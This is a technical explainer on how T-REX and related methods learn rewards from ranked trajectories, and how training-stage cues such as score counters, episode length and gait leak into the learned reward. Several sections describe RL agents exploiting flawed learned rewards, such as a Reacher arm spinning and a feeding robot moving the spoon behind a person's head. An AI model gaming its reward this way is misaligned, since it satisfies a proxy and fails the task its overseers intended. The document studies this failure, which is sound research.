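# Training-stage cues in rewards learned from ranked trajectories

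## How a reward is learned from a learner's ranked attempts

Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX) infers what a task rewards from recordings of attempts at it, ordered from worst to best. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced the method and tested it on Atari video games and simulated robots. Most of the recordings came from a learning program at successive stages of its training, so the poor attempts tend to be early and the good ones late. Many other features of the recordings also change as training advances, such as the number on the score counter, the length of the game and the way the program moves. A reward function fitted to the ordering can reward these features as well as, or instead of, what the task rewards.

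A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation, the probability of taking each available action. The return of an attempt is the total reward it collects. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that could account for it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm with a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to move the policy's action probabilities far in a single update. The true return is the total of the task's actual reward over an attempt, and the learned reward is the function that a method such as T-REX fits in place of the actual reward.

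Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator is already close to optimal. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumption is a poor fit for a demonstrator who is still learning. Their example is a film viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding on thrillers; an observer who takes the early choices at face value will get the viewer's tastes wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an alternative in which the observer receives the learner's successive policies, with trajectories from each, and looks for the reward function that explains every change from one policy to the next. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that the learner's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero can work out which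 actions are best, but has no guarantee of recovering the reward values.

T-REX needs less information than this. It uses only observations and a ranking, without the demonstrator's actions or any policy parameters. Brown and colleagues say that earlier methods look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, while T-REX looks for one that explains their ranking. A reward of zero everywhere justifies every demonstration, because it makes any behaviour optimal. But it can't explain why one attempt ranks above another, so a single ranked pair rules it out.

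### From checkpoints to a learned reward

In the standard experiment the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train an agent with PPO on the task's real reward and save copies of its policy at intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint.
2. Run each checkpoint and record the observations, which on Atari are screen images. One recorded attempt is a trajectory.
3. Order the trajectories from worst to best. The main 2019 experiments used true return for this. Brown and colleagues also tried the judgement of crowd workers and, on the simulated robots, simply the time at which the learner produced each trajectory.
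4. Pick two trajectories at random and cut a snippet from each, that is, a short run of consecutive observations. The two snippets have the same length.
5. Feed every observation in a snippet to a neural network that outputs one number, the predicted reward, and add up the numbers.
6. Adjust the network so that the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory gets the larger sum, and repeat over thousands of pairs.
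7. Train a new agent with PPO, using the network's output as its reward.

The experimenters used the real reward to train a learner whose attempts they could record, and sometimes to rank those attempts. The new agent never receives this reward. In principle, a person practising the task could replace the learner, and a person could do the ranking.

To write down the loss that this adjustment minimises, let $R_i$ be the sum of the network's predicted rewards over the snippet from trajectory $i$, let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights, on which every $R_i$ depends, and let $i \prec j$ mean that trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$:

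$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}, \qquad \text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \prec j} \log P_{ij}$$

The fraction $P_{ij}$ is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, and gives the predicted probability that the second snippet is better. Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss of a two-way classifier. T-REX took this form of loss from earlier work, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference between two clips' summed rewards gives the chance that one wins the comparison, just as the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

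For example, if two snippets have 50 observations each, and the network predicts an average reward of 0.10 per observation for the snippet from the worse trajectory and 0.12 for the snippet from the better one, the sums are 5.0 and 6.0. The predicted probability that the second is better is $e^{6}/(e^{5}+e^{6})$, or about 0.73, and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the two predictions were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the sums, so a gap of just 0.02 per observation adds up over 50 observations to rank the pair correctly with fair confidence. With a gap of 0.10 per observation, the loss falls below 0.01.

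In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues with human feedback, a person watched two clips of one or two seconds and said which was better, so the label was a judgement of the clips themselves. In T-REX, each snippet inherits the rank of the whole trajectory it came from, whatever happens inside it. In Breakout, a snippet where the ball hits nothing is still labelled better than one where the player clears three bricks if the first comes from the best game and the second from a poor one. The T-REX module in DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, computes the label in *ding.reward_model.trex_reward_model* by comparing the two trajectories' positions in the ranking, without using the snippets' contents.

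Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy and only weakly supervised. They accept the noise to get more training data, because 12 trajectories form only 66 pairs, too few to train an image network, but contain an enormous number of snippet pairs. The extra pairs add no new judgements, since the labels on 6,000 snippet pairs, about 90 for each pair of trajectories, all come from a single ranking of the 12 trajectories.

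### The Atari experiments

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full episodes from PPO checkpoints, usually 50 training updates apart. PPO learned Seaquest so quickly that they used checkpoints five updates apart for that game. On Enduro, PPO scored nothing until after 3,000 steps, so they started with the checkpoint at step 3,100.

The reward network received stacks of 4 consecutive frames, with the score and number of lives blanked out. It trained on 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. Enduro was again the exception. Short snippets did not produce an agent that could score any points, so the researchers used 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories, keeping only every third to sixth frame. They then trained a new PPO agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames and measured its performance by the real game score.

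The new agent beat the best of the 12 demonstrations in 7 of the 8 games. In the same seven games it also beat two established imitation methods, one that copies behaviour from observations and one that uses adversarial training. Four of the games show the range of outcomes:

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,345.8 |
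| Seaquest | 600 | 373.3 | 747.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 |

Each of these figures is the average score over 30 games for the best of three training runs, so a typical run may well have done worse. Hero, a maze game with walls to blow up and people to rescue, had by far the highest-scoring demonstrations of the four games in the table, but the agent trained on its learned reward never scored a point. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game.

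In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true return poorly on trajectories beyond the demonstrations, even though the game's result looks like the most impressive in the table. The agent had found a repeatable way to score by inducing an enemy to jump off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations contained. A high game score is therefore weak evidence that the reward network has learned what the game rewards, but good evidence that the method often produces a useful training signal from very little data. The method also worked despite considerable ranking error. When crowd workers ranked the same recordings, their labels agreed with the true order on between 59% and 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in 5 of 8 games.

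The method is still in use. DI-engine's documentation page for it, *TREX*, describes a run on LunarLander, a small simulated landing task, with checkpoints from iterations 1,000 to 9,000 of PPO training. The best demonstration had a return of about −50, and the agent trained on the learned reward reached 200. *TROFI* (2025) fits a reward to ranked snippets in the same way to train agents from a fixed dataset. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) treats T-REX as a standard baseline, and also constructs a counterexample to it, a one-step choice problem in which every reward function that best fits the T-REX likelihood still misjudges the optimal behaviour by a fixed margin. The counterexample confirms that a perfect fit to the ranking does not guarantee the right reward, but it is a theoretical worst case and gives little indication of how often the method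 fails in practice.

### What counts as a training-stage cue

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) divides the features of a recording into causal features, which influence the true reward, and nuisance variables, which do not. Nuisance variables can still correlate with causal features, either because the two share a cause or because of the data collection method. In recordings from checkpoints, the obvious shared cause is the amount of training behind each checkpoint, since more training makes the learner better at the task and changes other things too.

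A training-stage cue, then, is anything in a recording that meets three conditions:

- it reaches the reward model, either in a single observation or through the summing of rewards over many;
- it rises or falls with the ranking;
- the task does not itself reward it.

The file date of a recording tracks training perfectly, but it is harmless because the network never receives it. A background that flickers at random is visible to the network but has no trend over training. In Breakout, the number of bricks already gone tracks training and is visible to the network, but it fails the third condition because breaking bricks is how the player scores. The digits of the score counter meet all three conditions, since the game awards points for hitting bricks and the digits only display the result. A cue leaks when it helps predict the ranking and so receives weight in the learned reward.

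The third condition is sometimes hard to apply. In many games, staying alive earns no points, but a player who dies cannot score. The definition counts survival as a cue because an agent rewarded for survival itself may find ways to survive without scoring.

Training-stage cues come in four kinds.

Status displays are a game's on-screen readouts, such as the score, lives left, level or sector number, and fuel and oxygen gauges. Many change as play goes on, and a better player advances them further.

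Episode length is the number of steps before an attempt ends. In many games, better players last longer. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) measured four checkpoints of a PPO agent on Breakout and found that average episode length rose from about 203 steps to 1,021 as the average score rose from 1.9 to 41.2. The two snippets in a T-REX pair have equal length, so the network does not receive episode length directly, but long episodes contain late-game frames that short ones never reach. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because an episode that stops when the agent dies or falls over reveals information about the task.

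An observation's position within the episode is how far into the attempt it falls. A frame can show this through anything that accumulates or runs down during play, such as the number of enemies left. Position differs from episode length because long episodes have early frames too. It correlates with the ranking if snippets from better trajectories come, on average, from later in their episodes. T-REX's Atari sampling ensures this by requiring the better snippet to start no earlier than the worse one.

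The learner's manner of acting includes posture, rhythm, hesitation and any other habit that changes over training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the demonstrating agent first learned to crawl and only later tried to walk upright. The task is to move forward as fast as possible, using any gait.

Which of these cues are present depends partly on how the trajectories were ranked. If they were ranked by true return, all four can be present. The score counter is then the clearest cue, since the final score and the ranking are practically the same information. Episode length follows the ranking wherever longer episodes tend to score higher. Manner of acting follows it less reliably, because a late checkpoint sometimes plays a bad game, which produces a low-ranked trajectory that still shows late-training habits.

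Ranking by time reverses this by making rank and training stage the same thing. Any habit that drifts steadily over training then lines up with the ranking, even if it doesn't affect the return. Score and episode length line up with it only to the extent that the learner improves. Position within the episode can be present as a cue under either ranking, depending on how one cuts the snippets. In the time-ordered experiments of Brown and colleagues, the learners were simulated robots with no score counter, and every recording ran to 1,000 steps. Status displays and episode length therefore can't explain what the reward network learned there, which leaves the way the robots moved as the main candidate.

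## Why the ranking loss gives weight to a cue

The reward network is trained only to predict the order of each pair of snippets. Suppose the learned reward is $w_x x + w_z z$, where $x$ is the points that the task awards at an observation, $z$ is a training-stage cue at the same observation, and training sets the weights $w_x$ and $w_z$. A real network learns its own features from the screen, but its last layer usually takes a weighted sum of them too, so the two-feature case is a reasonable guide.

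### The gradient on each weight

Take one snippet from a trajectory and another from a higher-ranked trajectory. Let $\Delta X$ be the points in the higher-ranked snippet minus the points in the other, and let $\Delta Z$ be the same difference for the cue. The difference between the summed rewards, and the Bradley-Terry probability that follows from it, are

$$D = w_x\,\Delta X + w_z\,\Delta Z, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}$$

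The loss for the pair is $-\log P$, and its derivative with respect to $D$ is $-(1-P)$. Since $D$ changes by $\Delta X$ for each unit of $w_x$ and by $\Delta Z$ for each unit of $w_z$, a step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

$$\text{change in } w_x \propto (1-P)\,\Delta X, \qquad \text{change in } w_z \propto (1-P)\,\Delta Z$$

The factor $1-P$ is the same for both weights, and it is large when the prediction was wrong and small when it was confidently right. The only other factor is how much the feature differs between the two snippets. Neither expression depends on whether the feature produced the better performance or merely accompanied it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same complaint about reward models for language, that the objective models the preference label but not which qualities of the answer determined it.

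### Three checkpoints and a cue

Suppose a learner has three checkpoints, ranked in order of training. Snippets from the first, second and third contain an average of 1, 2 and 3 points respectively, and the points in each group are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The value of a cue on the screen, summed over each snippet, is exactly 1 for the first checkpoint, 2 for the second and 3 for the third.

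The cue orders every pair correctly, so a reward function that uses only the cue gets no labels wrong. One that counts points perfectly still gets 19% wrong if the three pairings of checkpoints are equally common. For two adjacent checkpoints, the difference in points has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so it has the right sign about 76% of the time. For the first and third checkpoints, the mean difference is 2, and the sign is right about 92% of the time.

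At the start of training, both weights are zero and $P$ is one half for every pair. The average difference is 4/3 for both the points and the cue, so the first step raises both weights equally. The weights then diverge because of pairs in which the lower-ranked snippet contains more points. For example, if a pair has $\Delta X = -1$ and $\Delta Z = 1$, $D$ is zero while the two weights are equal, and the pair pushes $w_x$ down by 0.5 and $w_z$ up by 0.5. About a quarter of adjacent pairs have a negative $\Delta X$, but no pair has a negative $\Delta Z$, so no pair ever pushes the cue's weight down.

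As training continues, $w_z$ grows without limit. Once $w_z$ is large, the average loss on an adjacent pair is close to $e^{-w_z - w_x + w_x^2}$, which is smallest at $w_x = 0.5$. If the cue were hidden, the best weight on points would be between 1 and 2. The cue therefore accounts for most of the learned reward and also reduces the weight on points, which are what the task rewards.

The true reward predicts the labels less accurately than the cue because each label comes from a whole trajectory, and a snippet is only a small and noisy sample of it. If a person had judged each pair of snippets by the points in them, the points would order every pair correctly, and the cue would order only 76% and 92% of pairs correctly.

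### Training stage as a common cause

The example has a simple causal structure. Training stage affects skill. Skill affects the return of the whole trajectory, and it also affects the points in any one snippet, along with a good deal of chance. The return fixes the trajectory's rank, and the rank fixes the label. Training stage also affects the cue, by a separate route. No arrow runs from the cue to the return. (A score counter has one extra arrow, from the points to the display, but still none in the other direction.)

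The points in a snippet and the cue therefore both indirectly indicate training stage, but the cue does so more precisely. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the cue without changing the play, for instance by repainting the digits, but the recordings contain no such changes.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state that, in place of interventions, a dataset would need every combination of the underlying factors to have some chance of appearing in the comparisons. They call this condition latent positivity. No amount of data can separate the effects of two factors that always go together, and separating them takes a lot of data if they usually do.

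Two recent experiments show the extreme case, in which a cue gives the right answer on all the training data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. A reward model can reach zero training error by using colour alone, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward trained to pick the odd one out of five foods, where the other four always came from one category, such as fruit. With fruit, the rule "pick the one that is not a fruit" is always right on the training data. On other categories, the reward often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

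In the three-checkpoint example the points and the cue do sometimes disagree, and so latent positivity might seem to offer a way out. It doesn't, because whenever they disagree the label sides with the cue. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, provide the theory to put numbers on this. They study direct preference optimisation, a way of training language models on pairs of answers, but for a weighted sum of features its loss has the same form as that of T-REX. When the predicted differences are small, the weights at which training settles have a closed form. For one true cause and one cue, with $E$ for the average over pairs, it reduces to

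$$w_z = 2\,\frac{E[\Delta X^2]\,E[\Delta Z] - E[\Delta X\,\Delta Z]\,E[\Delta X]}{E[\Delta X^2]\,E[\Delta Z^2] - E[\Delta X\,\Delta Z]^2}$$

and $w_x$ follows by exchanging the roles of $X$ and $Z$. Moya and colleagues identify two routes by which a cue gets weight. Either it differs on average between winners and losers, or it correlates with the true cause and takes over some of the weight that belongs there. They prove that one or the other is enough, except in special cases where the terms cancel.

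In the three-checkpoint example, $E[\Delta X^2] = 4$, $E[\Delta Z^2] = E[\Delta X\,\Delta Z] = 2$, and both differences average 4/3. The formula therefore gives the cue a weight of 4/3 and the points a weight of zero. The predicted differences here are too large for the approximation to be accurate, and the exact loss gives the points a weight of about 0.5, as calculated above. But both the formula and the exact loss give the cue nearly all the weight.

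The terms cancel, and the cue gets no weight, when the cue's average difference is exactly what its correlation with the points predicts. In the example, the correlation predicts 2/3, but the actual difference is 4/3. The difference is larger than predicted because the label contains information about training stage that the points in the snippet don't. If a label depended only on the points in the two snippets, with the kind of errors the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the best weight on the cue given unlimited data would be zero, unless the cue and the points were perfectly correlated. T-REX's labels also depend on training stage, and collecting more snippets from the same trajectories doesn't change that.

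Moya and colleagues argue more generally that more data from the same source reduces random error in the weights but does not change the cue's weight. They tested this on a neural network whose training pairs linked irrelevant features to the label. When they reversed the link, the network ordered only about 25% of pairs correctly, and adding more training pairs of the same kind did not help. They also trained a language model to choose between invented hotels. Its accuracy was 92% when irrelevant details, such as the building's age, correlated with quality, and 64% after they reversed the correlation. These tasks were artificial and built to contain a known cue, so the results confirm the mechanism but cannot be used to estimate how strong it is in ordinary data.

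### When an agent optimises the reward

Moya and colleagues show that weight on a cue hurts performance only if the cue's relation to the true cause changes after training, and in a harmful direction. For a language model, the change may come from new users or new topics. In T-REX, the final step can cause it, because a new agent searches over millions of frames for behaviour that raises the learned reward, and the effect of that search depends on the cue.

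The agent cannot influence some cues. If every episode has the same length and an on-screen clock runs at a fixed speed, the clock adds the same amount to the total reward whatever the agent does. The remaining weight on the points then determines which behaviour is best. The cue can still do harm indirectly by reducing that weight, and if the weight falls to zero, the agent has nothing to learn from.

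Pursuing other cues also helps the agent do the task. In Breakout, an agent can lengthen the game only by returning the ball, which breaks bricks. A reward that favours late-game frames could therefore train a good player for the wrong reason, and the mistake would not show in the game score.

Cues are damaging when the agent can raise them without doing the task, or by doing it worse. Hwang and colleagues use the existing term "causal Goodhart" effects for what happens when optimising a stand-in that correlates with good behaviour but doesn't cause it makes the actual behaviour worse. Even a small weight on a cue can cause this if the agent can push the cue far beyond its recorded values.

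### The experiments of Tien and colleagues

Tien and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this failure. Their three main tasks are simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target; in Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they took 324 trajectories and labelled all 52,326 pairs by true return. They fitted a reward network with the Bradley-Terry loss, trained an agent on the learned reward for a million iterations, and compared this agent with one trained on the true reward.

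| Task | Pairs ordered correctly in test | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The test pairs came from separate trajectories, so overfitting does not explain the agents' poor performance. The agents also did learn from the reward they were given, since in all three tasks the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the successful agent trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the first agent scored 45.0 on the learned reward and the second scored 3.4, although their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6.

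The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the training data, the arm's rotation speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward, and the network had given it a slight positive weight. The agent learned to rotate much faster than any arm in the recordings, so most of its reward came from a minor error in the weights.

Tien and colleagues then removed features from the network's input. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance from the tip to the target and the force of the action. The joint angles, the rotation speeds and the target's coordinates are distractors, meaning they do not affect the true reward. Performance improved drastically when all of these distractors were removed, and it fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. This is the most direct evidence in the study that irrelevant features in the input can spoil a learned reward. Removing them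 also raised test accuracy slightly, but across the study test accuracy was a poor predictor of the agent's performance.

In Feeding, removing the distractors brought no clear benefit, because the main error involved a relevant feature. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance, so the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A reward can therefore fail without any training-stage cue, and removing irrelevant features is only a partial remedy. Hiding relevant features made the results worse.

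More data had mixed effects. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded about 1%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, while the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. On LunarLander, the agent trained on the largest dataset had an average true return of −747, against 179 for the agent trained on the true reward. DI-engine's T-REX run succeeded on this same landing task. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they show that results can depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

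Tien and colleagues generated these trajectories by making a fully trained agent act at random for a set fraction of the time, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, rather than by recording training checkpoints. The amount of added noise, not the stage of training, therefore drove both performance and the features that varied with it. The experiments show that a reward fitted to rankings can rely on irrelevant features and that an agent will exploit them, but not that training-stage cues have this effect in T-REX. A side comparison with checkpoint recordings gives only limited evidence on that question.

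Tien and colleagues also used different labels from T-REX. They compared whole trajectories and labelled them by true return, so the true reward would have ordered every pair correctly. T-REX labels snippets by the ranking of the whole trajectories they come from, and those labels can be wrong for the snippets. The rewards that Tien and colleagues learned went wrong even without this problem. This suggests to us that T-REX's labels add to a problem that already exists with correct labels, although no one seems to have measured the two effects side by side.

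HalfCheetah was the exception. With 780 pairs, the learned reward again scored the poor agent trained on it above the good agent trained on the true reward. With 7,140 pairs it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it correctly scored the good agent higher. The agent trained on that last reward still succeeded only 33% of the time, against 86% for the agent trained on the true reward, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the reinforcement learning and not to the learned reward. They think the learned reward was right because the task is so simple. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. When the true cause is that easy to read from the inputs, a cue has less of an advantage over it. T-REX's good results on HalfCheetah fit this explanation, and for the same reason they are weak evidence about tasks where the network has to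 infer the true cause from images.

### When more pairs help

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that T-REX's reward could overfit to the rankings, but report that it extrapolates well in practice. They suggest this is "likely due to the powerful regularizing effect of having many pairwise ranking constraints". By this reasoning, each pair rules out some reward functions, and enough pairs should leave only good ones.

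Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, work out a version of this argument for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. Each ranked pair splits the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. They prove that if the splits are random, the remaining volume shrinks exponentially. Seven random splits are enough to remove 99% of the space, and 12 trajectories supply 66 pairs. But they say that random splits are not feasible in practice.

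The three-checkpoint example shows why the randomness matters. Each pair requires that $w_x\,\Delta X + w_z\,\Delta Z > 0$. A reward that depends only on the cue, with $w_x = 0$ and $w_z > 0$, satisfies this for every pair because $\Delta Z$ is always positive. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not rule it out. The constraints make it hard for the network to rely on features that vary without any trend, but they don't stop it from relying on a feature that rises with the rank.

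The ranking loss lowers the cue's weight when the higher-ranked snippet in a pair has the lower value of the cue. Ranking trajectories by true return can produce some of these pairs, because a late checkpoint can play a bad game and rank below an earlier one. No such pairs arise when the cue is the final reading of a score counter, or when it is a habit that drifts steadily over training and the experimenter ranks the trajectories by time alone.

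Experimenters can also build the missing pairs. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs whose members have equal true quality but different cue values, and choosing each winner by coin toss. In the three-checkpoint example, a tie would be two snippets with the same number of points and different cue values. If ties with the same spread of cue differences replaced half of the pairs, the approximate formula would give the points a weight of 0.44 instead of zero, and the cue a weight of 0.44 instead of 1.33. In the hotel experiment, ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% and left ordinary accuracy at 92%.

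A tie is useful only while the reward still depends on the cue. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive the gradient of a tie and find that it vanishes once the model scores both sides equally. They therefore pick the ties on which the model's scores differ most. In a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 75% for 500 ties chosen at random. Making ties requires knowing how to change the cue without changing the quality, which is easy for a score counter but may be impossible for a robot's gait.

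*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a different approach, giving the existing training pairs unequal weights and retraining. With the loss used here, reweighting can counteract a cue only if the data already contain pairs that contradict it. If $\Delta Z$ is positive in every pair, no set of positive pair weights will make the overall push on $w_z$ negative.

Some evidence suggests that even a supply of contradicting pairs may not be enough. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues took 10 new trajectories from the latest agent, ranked them against the old ones and each other, updated both the reward and the agent, and repeated this 50 times. An agent that exploits a cue should produce trajectories that expose it, with a high value of the cue and a low true return. Yet the learned rewards still scored well on test pairs, and the agents trained on them still performed poorly.

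## Scores, lives and other status displays: what masking removes and what it leaves

A score counter shows the total points earned since the game began, so a single frame reflects all the play before it. Suppose that an early checkpoint scores one point every 100 steps on average, a late checkpoint scores four, and the points arrive at random. If we compare a 50-step snippet from each, both starting at step 300, the late checkpoint scores more within the snippet in 73% of pairs, the early one scores more in 8%, and the rest are ties. At the start of the snippets, the counters average 3 and 12, and the late checkpoint's counter is higher in 99% of pairs. T-REX labels a snippet with the rank of its whole trajectory, so the counter predicts the label better than the play in the snippet does, and it still predicts the label when nothing happens in the snippet.

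A network can use the displayed score without interpreting its value. Brown and colleagues say they masked the score so that the network would not learn to rely only on that part of the screen and detect, for instance, the number of significant digits. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, their best demonstration scored 1,332 points and the average was 686, so a fourth significant digit appears only in the better games. A small image network can probably learn to detect an extra digit in a fixed place much more easily than it can learn what counts as a hit.

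An agent trained on a reward that reads the counter might still play well, because it can raise the counter only by scoring. But a network that counts digits gives the same reward at 1,000 points as at 9,999, so once the score passed 1,000, the agent would gain more from prolonging the game than from its next few points. The experiment would also have shown very little about the method, since most tasks outside games have no counter to read. Christiano and colleagues hid the score because of this second concern. A reward model could in theory infer the reward trivially from the score, and they wanted it to infer the reward from the dynamics of the game.

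### What each group masked

Masking replaces part of the screen with a constant colour. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues painted the score area black in all seven of their Atari games, and also blanked the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added expert demonstrations to the 2017 method and tested it on nine games. The only mask they describe is a black background over the score. Brown and colleagues give the longest list of masks of the three papers, in an appendix to their T-REX paper.

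| Game | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every game tested | Score | Score | Score, lives left |
| Also in Beam Rider | Enemy ship count | – | Sector number, enemy ships left |
| Also in Enduro | Speedometer | – | Bottom half of the dashboard, to hide the car's position in the race |
| Also in Seaquest | – | – | Divers found, oxygen meter |
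| Also in Hero | Not tested | – | Power level, inventory |

For Breakout, Pong, Q*bert and Space Invaders, the T-REX masks cover only the score and the lives.

The difference between the lists makes sense given the labels. In the two earlier studies, a label was a judgement of what happened in a clip. Christiano and colleagues told their labellers not to worry about whether one agent had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. With such labels, a display is a shortcut if it shows what the player is earning during the clip. Changes in the score show this, as do changes in the count of enemy ships, which drops with each hit. Enduro's speedometer shows it directly because, according to Ibarz and colleagues, points accrue continuously at a rate proportional to the car's speed. T-REX's labels come from the whole trajectory, so the sector number, the lives left and the number of divers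 found can be shortcuts even if they do not change during the snippet. None of the papers explains its list in this way, and only the masks on the score and lives come with a stated reason beyond hiding a particular quantity.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) describes a later method, based on T-REX, that samples many reward functions consistent with the ranking instead of fitting just one. Brown and Niekum tested it on five Atari games and, as in the earlier T-REX work, masked the scores and the information about lives.

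Designing each mask requires prior knowledge of the game. To hide the sector number in Beam Rider, the experimenter has to know where it is, that it rises as play advances, and that the player doesn't need it. That isn't much to know, but T-REX is meant for tasks whose reward nobody has written down, and in those tasks it may be less obvious what to hide.

### What a network does with a visible score

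The best evidence that a reward network will use a visible score comes from networks trained by regression, without rankings or comparisons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) had an expert policy play the game and trained networks to predict the game's actual reward at each step from the latest four frames. To find out which parts of the screen mattered, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed.

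The network relied most on the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. Michaud and colleagues attribute the difference to when each game updates its display. Seaquest updates it at the same step as it gives the reward, so the network can detect a scoring step from any change in the display's pixels. Breakout updates it one step later, so the network had to use the ball, which scores a point when it is close to the bricks and moving towards them.

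They then removed the score from the screen without retraining the networks. The Breakout network's predictions stayed the same, while those of the Seaquest network became much noisier. Finally, they trained PPO agents for 10 million steps with and without the score on the screen, using either the true reward or the learned one:

| Game and display | Return, agent trained on true reward | Return, agent trained on learned reward |
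|---|---:|---:|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

With the score display removed, the agent trained on the learned reward in Seaquest lost 24%, while the agent trained on the true reward lost 47%. In Breakout, where the predictions had not changed at all, the agent trained on the learned reward lost 37%. If reliance on the score had done serious damage, the agent trained on the learned reward in Seaquest should have lost the most. Removing the display cannot affect the true reward, so the losses of the agents trained on it must come from the change in their observations or from chance differences between runs. The table gives one figure per condition and no measure of spread, so we read it as weak evidence about how much the reliance on the score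 mattered for behaviour. Michaud and colleagues stress that a reward function can give very different outputs after such a change and still train a reasonable agent, but they recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari.

The result applies only partly to T-REX. It shows that a network will use the displayed score when that is the easiest way to get the right answer. But each label in this experiment was for a single step, so only a change in the displayed score was informative. In T-REX the score itself is informative, and a score that is one step out of date separates good games from bad ones almost as well as a current one. The delay that kept the regression network from using the score in Breakout should therefore not prevent T-REX from using it.

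### What the playfield still records

Masking the score does not remove the information in it if the rest of the screen also shows what has happened in the game. In Breakout, for example, a viewer can estimate the hidden score from the missing bricks.

Brown and colleagues made attention maps showing how strongly their reward networks' predictions depend on each part of the screen. They covered a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with the background colour, recorded the size of the change in predicted reward, and repeated this across all four frames of the input. For each game they mapped the observations with the highest and lowest predicted reward in a set of recordings that included play well beyond the demonstrations.

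In Breakout, the observation with the highest predicted reward had many bricks missing and the ball heading toward another brick. The one with the lowest had a complete wall. In the first observation, most of the weight was on the remaining bricks, with some on the ball and paddle.

Missing bricks are legitimate progress, but a reward based on the wall's appearance differs from the game's reward. The game rewards each brick once, when it breaks. A network that responds to the gap also gives reward on every later frame, so a brick broken at step 100 of a 1,000-step game is rewarded about 900 times. This still favours breaking bricks, and breaking them early, but it also rewards an agent for keeping the game going in front of a damaged wall. Such a reward would also fall to its lowest value just after a player clears the whole wall, because the game then puts up a new one.

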